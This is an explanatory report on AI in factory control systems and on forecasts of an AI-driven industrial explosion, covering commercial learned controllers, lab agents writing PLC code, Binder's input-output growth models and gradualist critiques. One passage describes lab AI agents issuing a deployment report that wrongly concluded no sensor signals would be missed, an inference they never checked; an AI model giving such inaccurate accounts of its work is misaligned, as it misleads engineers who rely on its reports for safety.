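# Forecasting AI in Factories and Industrial Control Systems: Why Predictions Are Unreliable and How to Decide Without Them

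## AI in factories and control systems, and what a forecast of it claims

Industrial control systems are the computers and devices that run physical machinery, such as refinery valves, packing-line conveyors and power-grid breakers. They are part of operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and drive physical equipment rather than handle office work. The US standards agency NIST also counts building automation and transport systems as operational technology. For decades, engineers wrote the rules that control systems follow. Manufacturers now sell control products that learn their rules from data or from trial and error, and researchers are testing software agents that write control programs. Anyone who buys, insures or regulates a plant that uses such technology would like to know beforehand what it will do. Forecasts exist, but they concern quite different things.

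### The control loop

A control loop has three parts. A sensor measures something about the process, such as the temperature in a tank. A controller, which is a device or program, compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator. The actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. This changes the process, which affects the sensor's next reading, so engineers call the loop closed. A bad command therefore helps create the conditions that the controller must respond to next.

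The standard rule for the middle step is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the gap between setpoint and reading, the command is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

so that it depends on the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants, and anyone can read them afterwards. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or trial and error, may hold thousands of numbers that nobody chose one by one.

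A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the rugged computer that executes such rules on the factory floor. Most PLCs follow what *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a synchronous scan cycle. The device reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts again. Supervisory software above the controllers gathers readings from a line or a whole site, shows them to operators and passes setpoints down. In a large chemical plant, both layers usually come as one product, called a distributed control system. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and logic, brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Its rules, and similar ones elsewhere in the plant, are called interlocks, and they block or force an action regardless of what the main controller commands.

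### How AI attaches to the machinery

Software that only advises operators has the least authority, and Honeywell, Emerson and ABB all offer it commercially. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, on the market since April 2026, warns operators of developing problems. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it, and Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that its warnings came, on average, five to ten minutes before the normal alarm would have. An average lead time is hard to judge without the rate of false warnings. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents that rank alarms and trace root causes in power and water plants while operators keep command. ABB's architecture separates advice from control. According to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*, customers can add AI decision support without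 touching the control layer.

Software that adjusts setpoints has somewhat more control over the process. Corrugated cardboard warps when its inner and outer paper layers differ in moisture, and skilled operators used to rely on experience to adjust the machine settings for each paper. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *MHI-MS Develops World's First AI-Based Corrugated Board Warp Control System* (2026) describes a model that learns from measurements of moisture, temperature and warp, and predicts the right settings for each type of paper. The company commercialised the system in November 2026 and plans to sell it worldwide.

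AI that commands equipment directly is also on the market. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that its CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November. Yokogawa's AI control uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and comes to prefer actions that score well. Yokogawa (2025) defines such a controller as one that can respond to situations outside its experience "to a certain extent", a definition that leaves the limit unspecified.

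AI control software has some operating history. Most of the detail on one early case comes from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no person read before publication, so the figures deserve some caution. According to the article, Yokogawa's software ran two valves of a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant's owner formally adopted it in 2023. The article also says the software needed 40 percent less steam than manual operation to hold the liquid level. That comparison doesn't show how much a well-tuned conventional controller would have saved.

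A larger case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with an amine solvent. Yokogawa announced their commissioning in October 2025. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that engineers built a detailed simulator, trained the controllers in it, tested them against disturbances, and only then connected them to the live unit, one subsection at a time. They left the plant's safety and interlock functions unchanged. Preliminary results show the unit using 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power. Honeywell is competing in the same market, and Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) names Borouge International as the customer.

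Software that writes control code has a different kind of authority, because it determines what the machine will do even though it may not be running when the machine is. In the weaker form, an assistant drafts code for an engineer to check. In the stronger form, agents write, install and revise the program, and the 2026 evidence for this comes from the laboratory. Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on a bench where three coloured lights represented a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used a real conveyor, camera and arm. The agents built a working sorting program, added visual inspection, and then changed the rule so that the arm picked up cubes and let everything else pass.

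The agents needed help. One wrote robot code that its instructions assigned to another agent, and delegated the job only after a reminder. When messages from the conveyor's input module failed their error check, the same agent first suspected wrong communication settings. It needed an outside request to inspect the raw bytes before it found that its own routine was reading five bytes of a six-byte reply. The most instructive error, which was relevant to safety, was in a deployment report. The report concluded that the program would miss no sensor signals while it processed an image, because it had already ordered the conveyor to stop. The agents had inferred this from the sequence of commands, but a belt takes time to stop after the order, and a sensor can change state in the meantime.

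Most factory robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Vision-language-action models instead turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, counts them among the first tools of the right type for factories run by agents, but judged in May 2026 that none of these tools was reliable enough for industrial use without supervision. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, add that agents with physical bodies need stricter guarantees of timing, accuracy and safety than software-only agents, because their actions directly affect equipment.

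Agents that coordinate a whole plant would have the most authority. Zhang imagines an order for a medical device housing. One agent proposes the design, another plans the process, and a scheduling agent negotiates with agents that represent individual presses, splitting the job between two machines when the best one is busy. Parts of this exist. Siemens copilots already assist with design work at Thyssenkrupp, and in December Emerson (2026) announced agents that operate process-simulation and refinery-planning software at a user's direction. Emerson's agents act on planning models, however, and do not operate the valves. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, likewise places language models mostly in business systems above the plant floor. A survey that Zhang cites found that 75 percent of agent systems for industrial automation were at technology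 readiness levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration in a realistic setting, and that only 9.1 percent came with evidence oriented towards deployment.

In late 2026, commercial AI gives advice, chooses settings and, in some process units, moves the valves. Most uses beyond these are still being tested.

### An example plant and three questions

The rest of this report uses an imaginary plant to illustrate the forecasting problem. Its chemical reactor turns a liquid feed into a product and releases heat. A learned controller adjusts the reactor's temperature and feed rate to save energy. Its makers trained it in a simulator, as at Fadhili, with a score that rewards low energy use and penalises product outside specification. A separate safety system shuts off the feed if the temperature passes a fixed limit. The product flows to a distillation column. The plant gets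 its steam from a boiler house that also serves neighbouring units, and its electricity from the public grid.

Suppose this controller learns that a slightly cooler reactor uses less steam. The reaction slows at a lower temperature, so unreacted feed can build up and may react all at once if the temperature later rises. Engineers can use simulations, trial runs and operating logs to investigate whether this particular controller will avoid those conditions. The answer may change when the catalyst ages or a new supplier delivers a different feed.

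Predicting how the controller will affect the systems connected to it is a separate problem. If the reactor suddenly draws less steam, pressure rises in the shared pipes and the neighbouring units' controllers respond. Rapid changes in the reactor's feed change the flow and composition of what reaches the distillation column. The reactor's controller could behave exactly as its designers expected and still cause trouble two units away, so a perfect record on the reactor would not show how it will affect the other units.

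A forecast may also claim to predict what will happen to industry if thousands of plants do the same. Adoption on that scale is plausible. Le Fil IA reports that more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975, in over 100 countries, and AI control is now a standard function of the newest version. Owners of older systems may upgrade slowly or never. A simulator of a single reactor cannot predict how quickly they will upgrade, what will happen to energy demand, output and jobs, or how many plants will end up with the same flaw in the same software. The steam savings at Fadhili are decent evidence about some controllers in one unit, but almost no evidence about how fast automated industry will grow.

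### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives one value, for example that the controller will cut the plant's steam use by 8 percent next year. A range forecast gives an interval, ideally with a probability, such as a 90 percent chance that the cut will be between 4 and 12 percent. One result cannot show whether that 90 percent was right. If such probabilities are accurate, about nine in ten of the intervals should contain the outcome over many forecasts.

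A conditional forecast states what happens if some condition holds, without giving the chance that it will hold. Suppose engineers give a 95 percent chance that a reactor stays within specification all year if its feed stays within the range they simulated. To get an unconditional forecast, they also need the chance that the feed stays in range and the chance that the reactor stays within specification if the feed does not. If those chances are 60 percent and 30 percent, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.69, or 69 percent. This is lower than 95 percent because it includes the possibility that the feed leaves the simulated range. People who repeat conditional forecasts easily forget the condition.

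China's "AI+ Manufacturing" plan, which Zhang describes, sets a target of 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. The target is what the government wants to happen, and it becomes a forecast only when someone judges whether the plan will succeed.

Any forecast that gives probabilities depends on where they come from. If a manufacturer has watched thousands of identical valves for years, it can measure the share that stick each year, and an engineer can design around that risk. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The reactor's owner, its neighbours and a regulator might disagree about which disturbances to simulate, or about how much energy saving justifies a given danger. Somebody can still write down a 90 percent interval, but its width will mostly reflect the model they chose. Deep uncertainty can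 affect a single controller as well as questions about the whole of industry, because the controller may meet a feed that nobody simulated.

Views on these problems fall into roughly four camps. The first holds that forecasters can calculate the growth of automated industry from a few measurable rates, such as how long a stock of machines takes to produce an equivalent stock. The second expects change to be gradual because of physical limits and the slow pace at which firms adopt new equipment. The third is more sceptical and holds that nobody can foresee the most important consequences. The fourth, common in safety engineering, holds that people can keep a system safe without predicting what it will do.

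## The view that the growth of automated industry can be calculated

People who think they can calculate the growth of automated industry rely on measures of its physical inputs. The steel, power and machinery that go into a new reactor, for example, can be counted without knowing how its controller will behave. National statistics already record what each industry uses up and what equipment it owns. If machines could also do the work of people, forecasters could use these records to estimate how fast industry could grow.

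These calculations assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly any human job at a competitive cost. Software that chooses setpoints or moves a few valves falls far short of that. If AGI is assumed, though, the argument is strong, because it rests on measured facts about production and does not depend on a theory of how any particular machine will act.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

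Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note they call rough, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, robots to replace those workers later, and very small machines eventually to build things faster than large machines can.

While people still do the physical work, an AI system could use the cameras and microphones on their phones to follow what they do, advise them and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double what an average worker produces. Running every firm as well as the best ones would triple output, and people leaving office jobs for manual work would double it again. Together, these gains multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. The forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* puts the tenfold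 gain "within a few years".

Multiplying the three gains assumes that equipment and materials keep up. In the example plant, better advice to operators might cut waste and stoppages, but the reactor can process only a limited amount of feed. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects much less from better management. He cites US figures showing that a factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more than the average factory from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

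Once robots do the physical work, including making more robots, the useful measure is the doubling time, which is how long their number takes to double. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about one year for self-copying robots, using two methods. One method uses 2022 figures for US manufacturing, whose buildings and machines were worth about twice what it produced that year. That ratio suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens because it thinks AI managers could make the equipment two to four times as productive.

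The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does manual work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it, because that cost is spread over a decade. Robots that multiplied this fast would need new factories immediately, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI planning then lowers it to about one year.

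The two methods reached the same number only after each was given a large correction whose size was a guess, so their agreement is not strong evidence. The paper's appendix also ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, which is noticeably slower than the figure in the main text.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so they take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines. They also extend the cost trends of other industries to 100 trillion robots, about a billion times the number of humanoids that existed in 2025. A cautious version of this calculation gives a doubling time of a few days, and an aggressive version gives less than a second. The latter result mainly shows that the trend is meaningless that far beyond the data.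 The animal comparison is better evidence that fast copying is physically possible, but animals only have to reproduce themselves, whereas an industrial economy has to make everything from valves to computer chips.

### The calculation with a single industry

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. To compile them, the US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The tables show, for example, how many dollars of electricity and ore go into a dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out.

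The method has at least one forecasting success, if Binder is right. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter article on the same work, he writes that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder doesn't say what demand Leontief assumed or how his projections for other products turned out, so steel may be an unusually accurate example. Leontief also had an easier task, because he was projecting five years ahead in an economy with human workers, while Binder applies the tables to a kind of economy that has never existed.

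The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it puts all its output back into production. This is now called the von Neumann growth rate. The blog post *Even if workers could live on air* (2014) applies the idea to an economy with zero wages, in which robots make robots, and points out that the maximum is still finite. Machines would still need materials and other machines.

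An economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Suppose it makes X units a year. Three numbers describe its methods:

- a is the amount of the product that it uses up to make one unit, as a power station uses some of its own electricity.
- k is the capital that it needs for each unit of yearly output. If k is 1, the machines are worth one year's output.
- d is the share of the capital that wears out each year.

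Each year the economy uses up aX as inputs and needs dkX to replace worn-out machines. It can turn whatever is left into new capital. Growing at rate g takes gkX of new capital a year, so

X = aX + dkX + gkX

and therefore

g = (1 − a)/k − d.

With a = 0.4, k = 1 and d = 0.05, g is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 per year. Growth compounds continuously, like interest that a bank adds at every instant, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by g, which gives 1.3 years. If the same production needs twice as much capital, so that k = 2, g drops to 0.25 and the doubling time rises to 2.8 years, which is why the capital requirement matters more than almost anything else in the calculation.

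The formula also helps explain why real economies grow so much more slowly. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. More investment would achieve little today because the extra factories would have no workers. If robots removed the need for workers but their owners reinvested only half of the surplus, the growth rate would be half of g and each doubling would take twice as long.

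Construction time slows growth too. A machine that takes T years to start working ties up resources that could have been multiplying in the meantime. Leaving replacements aside, the one-product economy then grows at the g that satisfies

g = 0.55 × e^(−gT).

A half-year delay lowers g to about 0.44 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.6 years. A two-year delay lowers g to about 0.30, for a doubling time of 2.3 years. The loss is limited because a given delay reduces growth less when growth is slower.

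### From one industry to 398

Real industries depend on each other, so Binder replaces the three numbers with three tables. A holds the inputs that each industry uses per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment and B the capital. If x is the list of all industries' outputs, and every industry grows at the same rate, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The unknowns are g and the mix of industries in x. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to tables with no negative numbers, guarantees that one particular mix achieves the highest steady rate.

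An example with two industries shows why the mix matters. Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity, and nothing wears out. Each machine takes a quarter of a unit of electricity to make. Producing one machine a year requires one machine, while producing one unit of electricity a year requires four. To make one machine a year, the economy therefore needs one machine in its workshops and 0.25 × 4 = 1 in its power stations. Adding one machine a year to a stock of two gives a growth rate of 0.5 a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 years. If producing a unit of electricity a year required eight machines, the stock would be three, growth would fall to 0.33 and doubling would take 2.1 years, even with no change in the workshops.

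The 2017 US tables cover 402 industries, and Binder's main model uses the 398 that appear as both an industry and a product. In the mix of output that grows fastest, construction makes up about 20 percent and machinery 17 percent, compared with 5 percent and 1 percent today. He finds broadly similar growth rates for other rich countries.

Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. "Emergency" means all plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column gives the doubling times if plants never stop.

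| Complications added so far | Today's running hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns of the table. His headline of a doubling "roughly every year" is a fair summary of every row except the bottom one, where people start to consume some of the output. For that row he uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner chooses growth of (g − ρ)/η, where g is the maximum rate, ρ is how much people discount the future and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Published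 estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so with little discounting people would reinvest between half and all of the surplus.

In the article, Binder says that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. That implies ten months with full reinvestment, which is close to his emergency figure before he makes mining more expensive or adds construction delays. His emergency figure with both changes would give about 28 months with half reinvested.

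Some of Binder's inputs are less reliable than the government tables. He assumes a $30,000 robot body that works around the clock, replaces labour at $30 an hour and so pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, but the plausible range of that estimate covers four orders of magnitude. In Binder's own series, when robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times the computing, the emergency growth rate drops from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about ten months to eighteen. Growth would still be extraordinary, but the difference is significant, contrary to the article's claim that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth.

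Energy is a bigger problem. According to Binder, building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. To account for more expensive ores and a switch to renewable power, he doubles the capital that mining needs, which leaves the emergency rate at 0.70. But when he models full electrification directly, the rate is 0.45 with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, before construction delays. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore grow more slowly than the table suggests. The article acknowledges this and puts such an economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

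### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and too few factories that make machines, so the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* addresses how long it would take to change that mix.

Binder begins with a simplified case. Investors divert a share s of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. With k again as capital per unit of output, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

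t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g

years. Diverting 13 percent of US output, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, gives a first doubling in about five years. With only 0.1 percent it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment more than a hundredfold costs only seven years or so, because most of the growth comes from the automated sector itself.

The full model covers 71 broader sectors and keeps consumption at today's level. An imaginary planner decides what each sector should build. The best plan hardly depends on the final goal. Whether the planner wants shoes or electricity, they should spend most of the time expanding the industries that make machinery and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the driver who detours to reach a fast road.

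In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because today's output of both is small compared with what the planner needs. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to grow, and Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size. Their output doubles in 4.3 years at today's running hours. Under emergency running it doubles in 2.4 years, or about four years if construction takes a realistic time. If people save half of output and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

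The count of years starts on the day AI can do all human work. Binder admits that investors might hesitate at first, and that early building projects might take longer than later ones. But industry might already have moved towards automation by then. It is also generous to assume a single planner who never misjudges what the economy needs, since real investors would compete for the same cranes and machine tools. Binder expects this competition to raise the prices of physical goods at first, and perhaps to draw more people into factory work during the boom.

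### Faster methods

Binder considers 2017 production methods a poor guide to an automated economy, because firms chose them when labour was expensive. In the third part of the series, he excludes capital that exists only for human staff, such as offices, and assumes cheaper, less durable equipment. He also brings back older methods, such as those of American industry in 1947, which used more workers and less capital for the same output and would suit an economy where labour is cheap. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, again assuming that everything is reinvested.

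The lower end of that range depends on the less certain adjustments. Binder is most confident about removing offices and similar overheads, which gives a doubling time of a little over nine months with the fastest construction times he thinks AGI could achieve. Adding older methods only for goods he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes of metal, brings it to about seven months. Shortening it further depends partly on how much simpler and cheaper each type of equipment could be. For his more aggressive case, Binder took those limits from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says no empirical measurements support them.

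The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers better technology, starting with energy. Binder calculates that power generation using today's utility-scale solar panels takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, longer than any other sector he lists. Much of a panel's mass is needed only to help it survive decades outdoors. By his estimate, a stripped-down panel built to last only a year could generate as much energy as was used to make it within days. After counting transmission lines, storage, factories and delays, he estimates that a solar power system of this kind could double in ten days to a month. He does not claim that the whole economy could grow this fast. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and he finds their limits harder to work out from physics.

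### Why the published doubling times differ

Much of the spread comes from counting different things. Forethought's six-year figure is based on the number of robots observed in the world while people do most of the work and firms buy robots only when it suits them. Robot numbers can also grow quickly without much effect on total output, because they start so low. In Binder's transition model, robots go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity output takes about four years to double. Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at some stage, but the world economy did not grow at anything like that rate.

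Binder uses the same method to get his figures of one year and four years, but one is for an economy with the ideal mix of industries and the other is for the United States as it is. The four-to-eight-month range assumes different production methods, and the ten-day figure covers only the power system. Even with production methods held fixed, the figures in his table range from six months to three years, depending on how long the plants run, what else he includes and how much people consume. Much of the apparent disagreement about the future therefore comes from different assumptions, which readers can look up.

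The estimates that agree are less independent than they appear. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two routes to a one-year doubling, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work. Both estimates also start from the value of existing US capital. Their agreement shows that the arithmetic is stable but adds little evidence that the shared assumptions are true.

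### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder's conditional forecast gives the fastest growth that present methods allow if AI can replace human workers and its owners reinvest everything. He also calls it a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to improve technology as well. Both descriptions are correct, so actual growth could be faster or slower than his estimate.

The condition covers reliability as well as intelligence. Binder's tables reflect the scrap, stoppages and accidents of factories that people run. If learned controllers wasted more product than human operators do, or if the same fault stopped many plants at once, each dollar of capital would produce less and growth would slow. The calculation of a maximum growth rate assumes rather than shows that the machines work about as dependably as the people they replace.

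An older objection concerns the mathematics of the growth models. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the case for growth about ten times faster than historical rates and assessed nine counterarguments, most of which they thought unlikely to settle the matter. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied that the result follows almost automatically from the models. In these models, growth never has to slow down if machines can replace workers and each new machine adds as much output as the last, but it eventually slows if each adds slightly less.

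If FAI is right, k in the one-product formula rises as the economy expands. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 more than doubled the doubling time. Binder's calculation avoids the part of the objection about research getting harder, because it needs no new discoveries. It still assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, except in mining, where he tests higher costs. That assumption is reasonable for a second copy of a factory with its own robots and power supply, but less safe for things that nobody can copy, such as good sites and rich ores.

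FAI also doubts that production can run far ahead of consumption, since there must be demand for the goods. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But if output doubles every year, a tenfold increase takes little more than three years. After that, his argument depends on people wanting new things, or on states building factories to gain power over each other.

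The most direct criticism came from the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The poster liked Binder's work and thought it showed that an industrial explosion is possible, but showed "very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because input-output tables don't show when AI will be able to do a pipefitter's job or whether governments will let it.

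Binder partly answers this by arguing that competition would make restraint hard to keep up. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would go to the next, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that did not. In the series' example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and after only two years the one that reinvests everything would have about twice the output of the one that reinvests half. Binder also argues that a few tasks that resist automation would delay growth without stopping it. These are reasons to expect fast growth once the technology exists, but they do not establish how likely that growth is or when it would begin. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The owner of the example plant would need that date before the growth rate could help in deciding whether to build a second boiler house.

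## The view that physical limits and slow adoption will keep change gradual

People who expect gradual change mostly accept that self-copying factories would multiply fast. But they doubt machines will soon be able to do nearly all human work, and they expect firms to take decades to install those that can. This view is also a forecast, with dates and growth rates that could turn out to be wrong, though its supporters often present it as simple caution.

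### Robot hands

Rodney Brooks has founded several robot companies, including the one behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he competes with humanoid makers for investors. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) called the present a golden age for putting robots to work, because phones, electric scooters and household appliances have made cameras, motors, batteries and processors cheap. But he objects to the idea that a humanoid can take over a person's job without any change to the job.

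Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoid robots are limited by their hands. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for industry. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla plan to teach their robots manual skills with video of people at work, but video doesn't record what those people feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a filmed test from a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

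The match test involved one person who had learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost it. A machine that never had touch might learn to do the job with other sensors. When a reader of the essay suggested this, Brooks answered that he was arguing only against training on ordinary video, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the essay's title.

Brooks argues more generally that machine-learning programs learned to recognise speech and label images only after engineers had prepared the data in ways that suit human hearing and sight. Speech software, for example, splits sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep compressed voices intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks concedes that language models became fluent without any of the physical experience researchers had thought necessary. Progress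 with robot hands could be similarly surprising, but language models learned from an enormous supply of text, and no comparable supply of touch recordings exists.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Hardware has improved since he wrote. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* reports that the company Sharpa has begun mass-producing a robotic hand that senses force and slip. But Sharpa itself says that general human-level dexterity is "still far off".

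Binder, by contrast, thinks the hardware is already good enough and only the control is missing. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote control to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. The hook is his best example, though its wearer can still feel forces in the rest of the arm, and Brooks counts that feeling as part of dexterity. Remote manipulators are weaker evidence because they show that a job is possible but not that it is cheap. Binder himself says they were worth using only where a person could not go.

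Part of the disagreement disappears if the jobs can change. Binder expects engineers to mount tools directly on robot arms and redesign processes that now require human fingers. A new version of the example plant could have valves and flanges that a simple gripper can work. In the existing plant, a fitter may have to reach behind a pump and find a bolt by feel. If Binder is right about simple grippers, poor robot hands would delay the automation of old plants much more than new ones. But redesign takes time, and Binder bases his yearly doubling on capital figures for plants built for people.

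The reactor's learned controller doesn't need hands. Even if Brooks is right about everything he says about hands, AI control could still spread through the chemical industry within a few years, unless something else slows it down.

### From a working demonstration to common use

Brooks thinks adoption is slow even when a technology works. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use typically takes another 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of continuous large-scale use. Hype has a much shorter time scale, and he blames many bad predictions on people who confuse it with the others.

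Brooks's main hardware example is the self-driving car. He saw a talk about one on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. The example fits his argument imperfectly, because the 1987 car was a research vehicle and his 20-year period is supposed to start with a finished product. He also chose his cases from memory. *Deployment at scale takes decades* includes a contribution he made 40 years ago, which took 30 years to start becoming practical. Such cases show that long delays are common, but estimating how common would also require counting the technologies that spread quickly.

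In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, its use in products and the spread of those products, and expect each stage to take its own time. They argue that adoption in safety-critical work runs decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates the stages with a language model, a legal research tool built on it and the law firms that have to be persuaded to buy the tool.

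Process control fits this pattern fairly well. Yokogawa's software took about four years to go from a trial to a standard function, which is quick for a cautious industry. Spreading it to other plants takes further work, because their equipment and feeds differ and engineers have to repeat some of the simulation and testing they did at Fadhili at each site.

The word "normal" has caused confusion. *AI as Normal Technology* also applies it to electricity and the internet, which had far-reaching effects. Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified that they do not mean "mundane or predictable", as noted in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone can therefore expect slow change and still think its consequences are impossible to foresee.

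Interest in the essay rose in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the follow-up from Narayanan and Kapoor, calls this strange, since their thesis never depended on a single product. They are right, but by the same logic a spectacular new model would not be evidence against their thesis either. A critique, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), attributes the essay's popularity mostly to people's wish that it were true, but that has no bearing on whether it is true.

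Binder gives a more substantial reply. He says that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that AI able to do any job would enter the economy more as newly arrived skilled workers do than as cars or railways did. He adds that a few years of delay would matter little compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will exist. His argument is persuasive for work on computers that firms already own. It is less persuasive for a chemical plant, which has to stop a unit to change its equipment, and whose owner has to show that the new arrangement is safe. However, people did the installing in all of Brooks's historical examples of delay. AI that could survey a plant, build the simulator and write the safety case would speed up its own adoption, which no earlier technology could do.

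### Economists who expect small gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate in 2024. He calculated that over ten years AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour or equipment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Over a decade, output would rise by about 1 percent under Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent under theirs.

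Binder objects that Acemoglu's figure essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. For that reason, the estimate is now a poor forecast for 2026 onwards. It is still a useful reminder that a technology can impress its users and yet affect only a small part of the economy's costs. Binder's own series notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

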